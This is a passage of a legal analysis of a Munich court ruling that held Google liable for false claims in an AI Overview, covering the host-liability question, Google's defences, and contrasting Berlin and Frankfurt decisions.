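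The main legal question was whether the AI Overview was Google's own content or other people's. German courts normally hold a search engine operator liable for other people's pages only after someone has reported an obvious violation to it. The Munich judges decided that an Overview is Google's own content because it presents a new answer in its own words and, in this case, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers this theory of liability unusual.

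Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a statement isn't excused because readers can disprove it, and that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The publisher also didn't have to prove that Google was at fault, so careful testing before release would not have prevented the order.

The false text had disappeared by then, but the court still saw a risk that it would return. Google had not signed a binding promise to stop, and the court could not rule out that the algorithms would repeat the statements. This is sensible because the system can answer the same query differently each time.

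The number of errors a large service makes could have supported Google's argument at the hearing that liability for such statements would make it impossible to use AI in search. The court found that Google had offered no evidence for this and could at least compare its answers with the pages behind them. Xu and colleagues did this automatically for 98,020 claims, so such checks are feasible on a large scale, although they would miss some errors and delay or block some good answers.

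The ruling shows that high average accuracy is no defence when a company asks a court to stop a particular falsehood. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI Overviews are safe overall, because even a very safe product could defame someone. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product would need to know its failure rate, but this court did not.

German law is also unsettled. In June, Google was preparing to appeal the Munich ruling, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). Four days after that ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case, in which a perfume company had complained about AI-generated content on imitation scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). The Berlin judges thought users would understand the answers as summaries of other websites, and refused to treat them as the search engine's own commercial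 statements, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). In an earlier case, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the Overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).
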